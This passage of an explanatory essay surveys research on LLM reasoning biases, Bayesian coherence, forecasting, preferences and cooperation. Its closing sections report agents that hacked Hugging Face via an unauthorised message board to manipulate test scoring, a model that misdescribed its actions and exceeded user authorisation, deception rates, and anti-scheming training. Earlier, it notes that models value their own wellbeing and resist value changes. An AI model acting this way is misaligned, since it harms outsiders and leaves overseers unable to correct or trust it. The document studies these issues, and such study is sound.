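|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |

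A single score for "bias" would hide differences between the models. A wrong suggestion badly misled both GPT models, but both Claude models tested were slightly more accurate with it than without it. Qwen3-Next was by far the most likely to persist with a failing approach.

When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The order mattered mainly when the models had to find and open the documents themselves. Claude Opus 5 often didn't open the document that supported the right answer when the one supporting the wrong answer came first. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of those cases, but never in the 58 cases where it did open the right document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document almost every time and still chose the wrong answer in 69% of those cases.

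The two models would therefore need different corrections. Telling a model to read both sides could help if it tends to stop reading too early, but not if it reads the evidence and then misjudges it. Xiao and Yu found that such instructions sometimes led models to open more opposing evidence while their accuracy fell.

These experiments show that recent models still have biases on material they can't have memorised, but they don't show whether people would do better, because they don't compare the models with people doing the same task. In the experiment on document order, the models also had only three actions in total for searching and opening documents, and a person with so little time might also rely on the first result.

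### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

Researchers can also use Bayes' rule to test a model's rationality without asking it a famous question. They measure how likely the model considers a hypothesis and a piece of evidence, calculate how much the evidence should change its belief in the hypothesis, and check whether the belief changes by that amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this with short texts in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*

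For example, a model might read a conversation about literature and assign probabilities to the speaker's favourite author being Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the researchers compared:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

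Under Bayes' rule, the two are equal. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 2 on Austen against Shakespeare, and assigns the sentence four times as high a probability coming from an Austen fan as from a Shakespeare fan. The odds should become 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1 in favour of Austen. If the model moves only to 1 to 1, it has multiplied the odds by 2 instead of 4, which is half the expected update on the logarithmic scale.

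The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over thousands of such cases. It would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian and about 0 for a model whose beliefs moved at random. A small version of GPT-2, from 2019, scored 0.48, while a Qwen 2.5 model about a hundred times larger scored 0.74. The coefficient correlated strongly with size across the models, and was also higher for models that did better on several standard tests.

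But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always made half of the expected update would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measured how much the models' beliefs moved for each unit of expected update. The models in their main comparison made only about 30% to 48% of the update that their own probabilities implied. Larger models generally came closer to the full update.

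These models all had at most about 15 billion weights and had only been pretrained, so they are far from the systems people use today. The study also had no human participants.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee truth, because the test takes the likelihoods from the model itself. Someone who believes the moon landings were faked might think a forger would have produced exactly the photographs that exist. By her own likelihoods, the photographs are equally likely either way, so she follows Bayes' rule by not changing her mind when she sees them. She would do very well on this test despite her false belief.

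A more realistic test uses the records of London's Old Bailey court. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits historical trials into pieces of evidence and shows models the evidence in three rounds, starting with either the evidence against the defendant or the evidence in the defendant's favour. A Bayesian would reach the same final belief in either order.

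Larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came fairly close to this without any instructions. They became more confident of guilt when the evidence was stronger, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. When the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, their stated beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer. Smaller models were more erratic. Cheng and colleagues had another AI model rate the strength of each piece of evidence, and people mostly agreed with its ratings. But nobody knows exactly how much a witness's testimony should count, so the Bayesian answer is only an estimate.

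### Predictable changes of mind

A rational person can't know in advance which way her next piece of evidence will move her. If she expected to become more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*:

E[new belief − current belief | current belief] = 0

Suppose she thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true and is about to see the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. The test will support the claim with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, in which case her belief will rise to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. Otherwise, her belief will fall to 0.12/0.44, or about 27%. Her average belief after the test is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60, the same as before, because the fall is less likely than the rise but larger.

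*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test for LLMs. It checked, across many questions, whether a model's belief at the start of its reasoning predicted how that belief later changed. The score is the slope of the best-fit line when the change is plotted against the starting belief.

For example, a model might consider four questions:

| Belief before reasoning | Belief after reasoning | Change |
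|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| 80% | 86% | +6 points |

When the starting belief is 20 points higher, the change is 4 points higher, so the Martingale Score is 4/20 = 0.2. The model's belief tends to move further in the direction it already leaned. A score of zero would mean the starting belief doesn't predict the change in this way.

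The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with three kinds of instruction on three tasks: forecasting events, judging opinions posted on a debating forum, and deciding whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and task had a positive score, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The average score for each step of reasoning was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. These scores are small, but the effect can build up over many steps. Telling the models to think critically reduced the effect somewhat in forecasting but not in the other two tasks.

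When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 combinations showed a significant effect. That result fits Mercier and Sperber's view that reasoning works better in an argument than alone. But debate didn't solve the problem in general, because 11 of the 18 debates about papers still had significantly positive scores.

Models that were more entrenched also made worse forecasts. When models reasoned step by step, an entrenchment score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, while an entrenchment score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. Entrenchment therefore seems to matter in practice, although a third factor could cause both entrenchment and inaccuracy.

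The Martingale Score can't identify a good reasoner by itself, because a model that never changed its mind would score exactly zero. He et al. also had GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimate what it believed, so the scores depend partly on GPT-4o's judgment, although two human raters largely agreed with it. The results count against the claim that these models are good Bayesians. But the study didn't test people, who also tend to become more attached to their opinions, so it doesn't show whether the models are better or worse than people.

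### Using a base rate and condemning it

In a 2019 study by the psychologist Jack Cao and his colleagues, people were inconsistent in how they treated judgments based on group statistics. They used the fact that most pilots are men when estimating who was likely to be a pilot, but thought badly of someone else who made the same kind of judgment about doctors. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared the results with Cao's human data.

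Each model was given a scenario in which a man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated how likely the man was to be the pilot, then revised its estimate after being told that one of the two had communicated with air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it was given a second scenario, in which a man and a woman had both performed surgery and a "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

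GPT-4o and Claude updated their own estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and about as well as people did. They then judged Person X more harshly than people did. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, while GPT-4o's were all 2 and Claude's were all 1. In a separate experiment, each model could give Person X up to 30 cents of imaginary money. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who used the base rate and 15 cents to one who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave about the same amount to both.

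Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' responses were easier to defend than people's. In another experiment, the models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, whatever the base rate, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong.

The excuse no longer holds if some nurses perform surgery. Suppose the man starts with a 70% chance of being the doctor, and 60% of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery. If he performs surgery, the chance that he is the doctor rises to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.015), or about 97%. For a woman who starts at 30%, it rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.035), or about 84%, so Person X is right in this case. Most people thought that some nurses perform surgery, so their own beliefs supported the statement they condemned.

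The evidence against the models is stronger for other jobs. They also condemned Person X for saying that a man carving a pig is more likely to be a butcher than a woman doing the same, and for similar statements about firefighters and construction workers. People objected much less to these statements. Many people who carve a pig aren't butchers, so the base rate is relevant. The models seem to have applied a general rule against such comparisons without considering whether each was accurate.

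They were also more sensitive than people to the order of the questions. In the experiment with doctors and nurses, Claude reported complete certainty every time if it was asked how often each group performs surgery before it gave its other estimates. When that question came last, its answers varied, with a median of 95%.

### Biases that are stronger in models

In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested the moral advice of several 2024 LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by giving them realistic dilemmas and comparing their answers with those of Americans.

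People often judge a harmful action more severely than a failure to act that does the same harm, which psychologists call *omission bias*. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would lead to a better overall result, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Some philosophers would defend this preference because they think killing and letting die are morally different, so it is an error only on some moral theories.

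Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while people didn't. This second finding is harder to defend, because no moral theory recommends giving advice that depends on how a question is phrased. Suppose someone discovers that a colleague is stealing and asks a model, "Should I report her?", and the model says no. If he had asked, "Should I keep quiet?", it might also have said no, which would mean that he should report her.

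The researchers compared models with and without the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. Developers may therefore be able to remove these biases, but they can't assume that a model with fewer of the classic human biases has fewer biases overall.

### Forecasting against the public and the experts

Forecasting tests avoid several of these problems. Nobody knows the answers in advance, so a model can't have memorised them. The Brier score compares forecasts with what actually happened, so even perfectly coherent forecasts score badly if they are wrong.

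The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which regularly tests LLMs on new questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others ask how published statistics will change. FRI compares the models with members of the public and with *superforecasters*, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty because forecasters don't all answer the same questions.

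In *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future?* (2025), FRI reported these results:

| Forecaster | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released in 2023) | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.5 (released in February 2025) | 0.101 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 0.081 |

By then, the best models had overtaken the public's median forecast, which had been second only to the superforecasters a year earlier. The remaining gap between the models and the superforecasters was fairly small, roughly the difference between a calibrated forecaster who is 91% sure of every answer, with a Brier score of about 0.08, and one who is 89% sure, with a score of about 0.10.

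The human scores come from a group's median forecast, which is usually better than a typical member's forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. A model that beats the public's median therefore beats most individual members of the public by a wider margin. On market questions, though, models with access to the market's forecast can also do well by copying it, which is sensible but relies on the traders' judgment.

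FRI estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection assumed steady progress. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so the 2025 scores don't establish whether models or superforecasters are ahead now.

AI systems have also competed with people in forecasting tournaments. In summer 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a regular contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. An AI system reportedly won a Metaculus Cup in 2026. Such systems usually do more than put each question to a chatbot. Mantic's, for example, splits the work among several models.

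Winning one tournament takes luck as well as skill. Suppose two forecasters answer 60 unrelated questions about events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One says 70% every time, and the other says 80%. The second is overconfident but has about a one-in-six chance of getting the better Brier score, which happens if at least 46 of the events occur. With hundreds of entrants, some overconfident forecasters will probably finish near the top by luck. Strong results in several tournaments are therefore better evidence of skill than a single win.

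AI systems can also spend more time on forecasting than most people can. The Metaculus Cup scores accuracy for as long as a question is open, so reacting quickly to news helps. A program can check every question several times a day for months, while most human entrants have jobs. It could therefore win by updating more often, even if its judgment on any given day were no better. That may not matter to someone who needs a forecast, but it makes a win weaker evidence that machines reason better than people.

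## Do AI systems that reason better behave better?

Researchers can score a model's forecasts against later events, but not its values. To study those, they ask it to choose between outcomes, watch how it treats other players in games, and examine what it does when it works alone. Each method has produced some evidence that a model can reason better without behaving better.

### Preferences inferred from thousands of choices

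In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made 23 LLMs choose between two of them at a time. They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models with no clear preference pick "A" regardless of which outcome it stands for.

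They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time when their averages are 1 apart and 98% of the time when they are 2 apart.

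A model with no stable preferences would fit this formula badly because it would often choose in circles, preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin flips would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in under 1%. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more coherent preferences and came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. In answers to open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

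Coherent preferences can still be objectionable. To compare the values that models put on different lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each group:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, while a and b depend on the group. Suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first. One life in the first country then has the same utility as about ten in the second, because e^2.3 is about 10. GPT-4o's choices implied roughly this exchange rate between Japanese and American lives. They also implied a higher value for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American, though its answers to direct questions may contradict such preferences.

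On the positive side, larger models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed. The models' preferences also grew more alike as they became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the agreement gives little support to the view that good reasoners discover the same moral truths.

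The researchers also trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73% to 91%. They could therefore change its preferences without first making it a better reasoner.

### How stable are these preferences?

Models sometimes give different answers when researchers present the same question differently. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports this for surveys meant to measure which culture's values a model shares. Mazeika and colleagues had already tested for this in their own work by translating their questions into other languages, rewording them, changing the labels on the options and inserting long passages of unrelated computer code. GPT-4o and its smaller version ranked the outcomes in much the same way each time.

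These changes left the model's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could change a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life to about four, or to about twenty-five. The rates are fragile because the curve is logarithmic, so a change of only 0.9 in b is enough to shift them by that much.

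When the same researchers asked models to compare countries, for example by which has the more interesting culture, the most capable model was the most sensitive to context. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, against 15 of 60 for a small Llama model. This complicates the claim that preferences become more stable as models improve. But a capable model may be more skilled at imitating the author expected in each context, much as a good writer expresses different opinions in a school essay and a Reddit post.

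A stable ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first confirmed that seven newer models had coherent preferences, which predicted about 94% of held-back choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. If the preferences worked like human desires, a model should have written better when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly.

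The models didn't write detectably better text when the prize was more desirable. Judges who couldn't see the prizes preferred the text with the more desirable prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of doing better, since judges preferred the text written after urging them to try hard 77% of the time. The prize did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' texts beat those with no stated prize only 40.5% of the time.

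That last result suggests that some values do affect a model's work, perhaps because developers train models to avoid helping with obvious harm. Slama and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The objectionable exchange rates could therefore matter when someone asks a model to recommend a charity, even if the model doesn't pursue them as goals.

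Models can also be inconsistent when they judge other people's preferences. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, she should be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus $80. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026) asked six LLMs to estimate such amounts from a description of what someone wanted, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could explain. An assistant with good values could still serve its user badly if it misjudged their preferences in this way.

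### Models that reason at length cooperate less

Economists use simple games to study conflicts between a person's own interest and a group's. In one version of the *public goods game*, four players each have 100 points and decide whether to contribute them to a shared project. The project doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does. But a player who keeps her points while the other three contribute ends with 250.

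Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play this game 100 times. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced cooperation, by about 58%.

They then compared four pairs of models, one of each pair designed to reason before answering. In the *dictator game*, a model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to give the other 100 points, which double on the way. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it:

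| Models | Average points given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

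In every pair, the reasoning model gave less than the other, but the size of the difference varied enormously. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with it. A model's training may therefore affect cooperation more than whether it reasons. In most pairs, the two models also differ in training, so GPT-4o's results with and without added reasoning steps are better evidence that reasoning itself reduced cooperation.

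In repeated games, the choices of the reasoning model, o1, were bad for its group. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. When the two models played together, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o gradually contributed less, and groups with two of each model ended with less than 50% cooperation.

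Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a more complicated game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every player got 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Players also chose between a group without sanctions and one that gave each member 20 more tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. A reward cost one token and gave its recipient one, while a punishment cost one and took three from its recipient. If nobody used rewards or punishments, each member of the second group would end a round with 52 tokens under full contribution and 40 under no contribution.

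The human figure in this table comes from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), which inspired the game:

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
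| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The reasoning models gave less than the others on average. But o3-mini gave more at higher reasoning effort, contrary to what the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests. The high-effort result comes from a single run, so it could be a fluke. In that run the players earned less than if they had all joined the second group and done nothing, partly because each punishment destroyed four tokens in total.

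### Worse values, or a different reading of the task?

In the four-player game, contributing 100 points returns 50 to the contributor and gives 50 to each of the other three. If w is how much she cares about another player's point compared with her own, she should contribute when:

150w > 50, or w > 1/3

This holds whatever the other players do. If the points represented real benefits to real people, a player who kept them would care about each of the other players less than a third as much as she cares about herself.

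But the points were imaginary, and the instructions described a game without giving the model a goal. Even a kind person doesn't give away her money in Monopoly. A reasoning model may recognise a textbook problem and assume, as textbooks do, that each player wants the highest score. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's last step of reasoning was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", though nobody had asked it to.

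The models' explanations in the seven-player game support the same conclusion. Llama wrote that a full contribution would maximise the project's earnings and "by extension, my own payoff". A full contribution doesn't maximise Llama's own payoff unless other players respond with rewards or larger contributions, because with all seven players in one group, each token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who contributes it. The reasoning model o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for a single round without sanctions. In these examples, both models gave their own payoff as a reason, but the one that cooperated did worse arithmetic. More cooperation therefore doesn't have to mean better values, although a model's explanation may not reveal what determined its choice.

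A model might also cooperate if told to consider everyone's interests. Li and Shirado cite research in which such explicit instructions led LLMs to suggest cooperative options, and they don't claim that the models can't cooperate. But the default still matters, because a company that asks an agent to negotiate with suppliers may not think to tell it to treat them fairly. An agent that assumes it should win at the suppliers' expense could do harm without having selfish desires.

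### More intelligent people can cooperate more

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Rand's team concluded that people cooperate intuitively and become more selfish when they reflect, though other researchers dispute this.

Intelligence seems to have a different effect when people meet repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos split participants into two halves by intelligence test score and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others from the same half. In the long run, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more. The effect was strong when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a larger loss later. Agreeableness and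 conscientiousness also increased cooperation, but only temporarily.

The prisoner's dilemma from the AI experiments shows why intelligence could help. Two players who both give earn 200 points each per round, and two who both keep earn 100. Someone who keeps her points while her partner gives earns 300. Suppose the partner will stop giving for good once she does this, and there is always a probability d of another round. Her expected totals are:

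always give: 200 / (1 − d)

always keep: 300 + 100d / (1 − d)

Giving earns more than keeping when d, the chance of another round, is above 0.5. With a 75% chance of another round, a player expects 800 points from giving and 600 from keeping. With a 25% chance, she expects about 267 from giving and 333 from keeping. A selfish player who thinks ahead will therefore cooperate in the first case, while one who thinks only about the current round won't.

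More intelligent people may cooperate because they see this advantage, not because they are kinder. By that standard, the o1 groups reasoned badly, since they still cooperated only about 20% of the time while earning far less than the GPT-4o groups. But Li and Shirado deliberately didn't tell the models how many rounds they would play, and people in the 2019 study had many more chances to learn from experience. The human and AI results also come from different games, so they don't establish that intelligence affects people and machines in opposite ways.

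### Choosing who gets a kidney

In some moral decisions nobody can gain by being selfish, so the models' answers show more directly which factors they give weight to. Researchers led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State described two patients who needed the same kidney and asked several LLMs to choose between them. The patients differed in age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. The researchers compared the models' answers with those hundreds of people had given to the same questions in earlier studies.

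*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that the models often fixed on one characteristic, such as drinking, while people balanced several. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, though people often expressed indecision.

Differing from people isn't always a moral failing. The participants had no specified medical training, and Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision to avoid responsibility for the choice. A model that consistently applied one defensible rule might be fairer than a person who changed her mind from case to case.

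But consistency becomes a problem when many hospitals rely on the same model and the answer is unclear. Suppose 60% of people would give the kidney to a parent who drinks and 40% to a childless patient who doesn't. If different people made 1,000 such decisions, about 400 kidneys would go to the childless patients. A model that always chose the parent would give those patients none. It would treat a close call as an obvious one, much as an overconfident forecaster does. The study didn't test whether models that reason better make this mistake less often.

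### What capable agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents also misbehaved outside the artificial settings of games and questionnaires. In July, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released an independent investigation the same day.

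According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

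These agents cooperated very well with each other, so a high score in a public goods game would be little reassurance about how a group of agents will treat outsiders. The incident also fits the idea of instrumental convergence, since influencing the scorer helps with almost any scored task. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of a post she wrote about it suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task.

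METR's investigation was brief, with three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days, and it didn't experimentally compare stronger and weaker reasoners. Still, the agents' skill clearly made the harm possible, because less capable agents couldn't have carried out such an attack.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

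According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This persistence could be connected to its faults, because an agent that won't give up has more chances to overstep a limit. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. The public accounts don't give the rates of deception, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

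### When newer models behave better

Developers have also measured better behavior in newer models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for its earlier reasoning model o3. In another test, OpenAI removed the pictures from questions about images. o3 still gave a confident answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

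These are a company's figures about its own products, and a lower rate doesn't guarantee less harm. A model that deceives someone in 4.8% of tasks does so 48 times in 1,000 tasks, but a more useful model with a rate of 2.1% does so 210 times if it handles 10,000 tasks, and it may have access to more important systems.

Reasoning can also directly support good behaviour if developers train models to use it that way. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across a range of tests, the trained model secretly broke rules or withheld information in 0.4% of cases, down from 13% before the training. Part of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because the trained model more often recognised that it was being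 tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself improved its behaviour.

Even with that caveat, the experiment changed o3's conduct much more than its general ability. Together with the retrained Llama model and the wide differences among reasoning models in the cooperation games, it is good evidence that capability and conduct can vary independently in current LLMs. It can't establish how an ideally rational mind would behave. All these models have biases and learned their aims from human text and developers' rewards, so a follower of Kant can say that they aren't yet rational enough to test his view. A follower of Hume can answer that o3's ability to reason hadn't been enough to make it honest, so it needed training on rules against deception.
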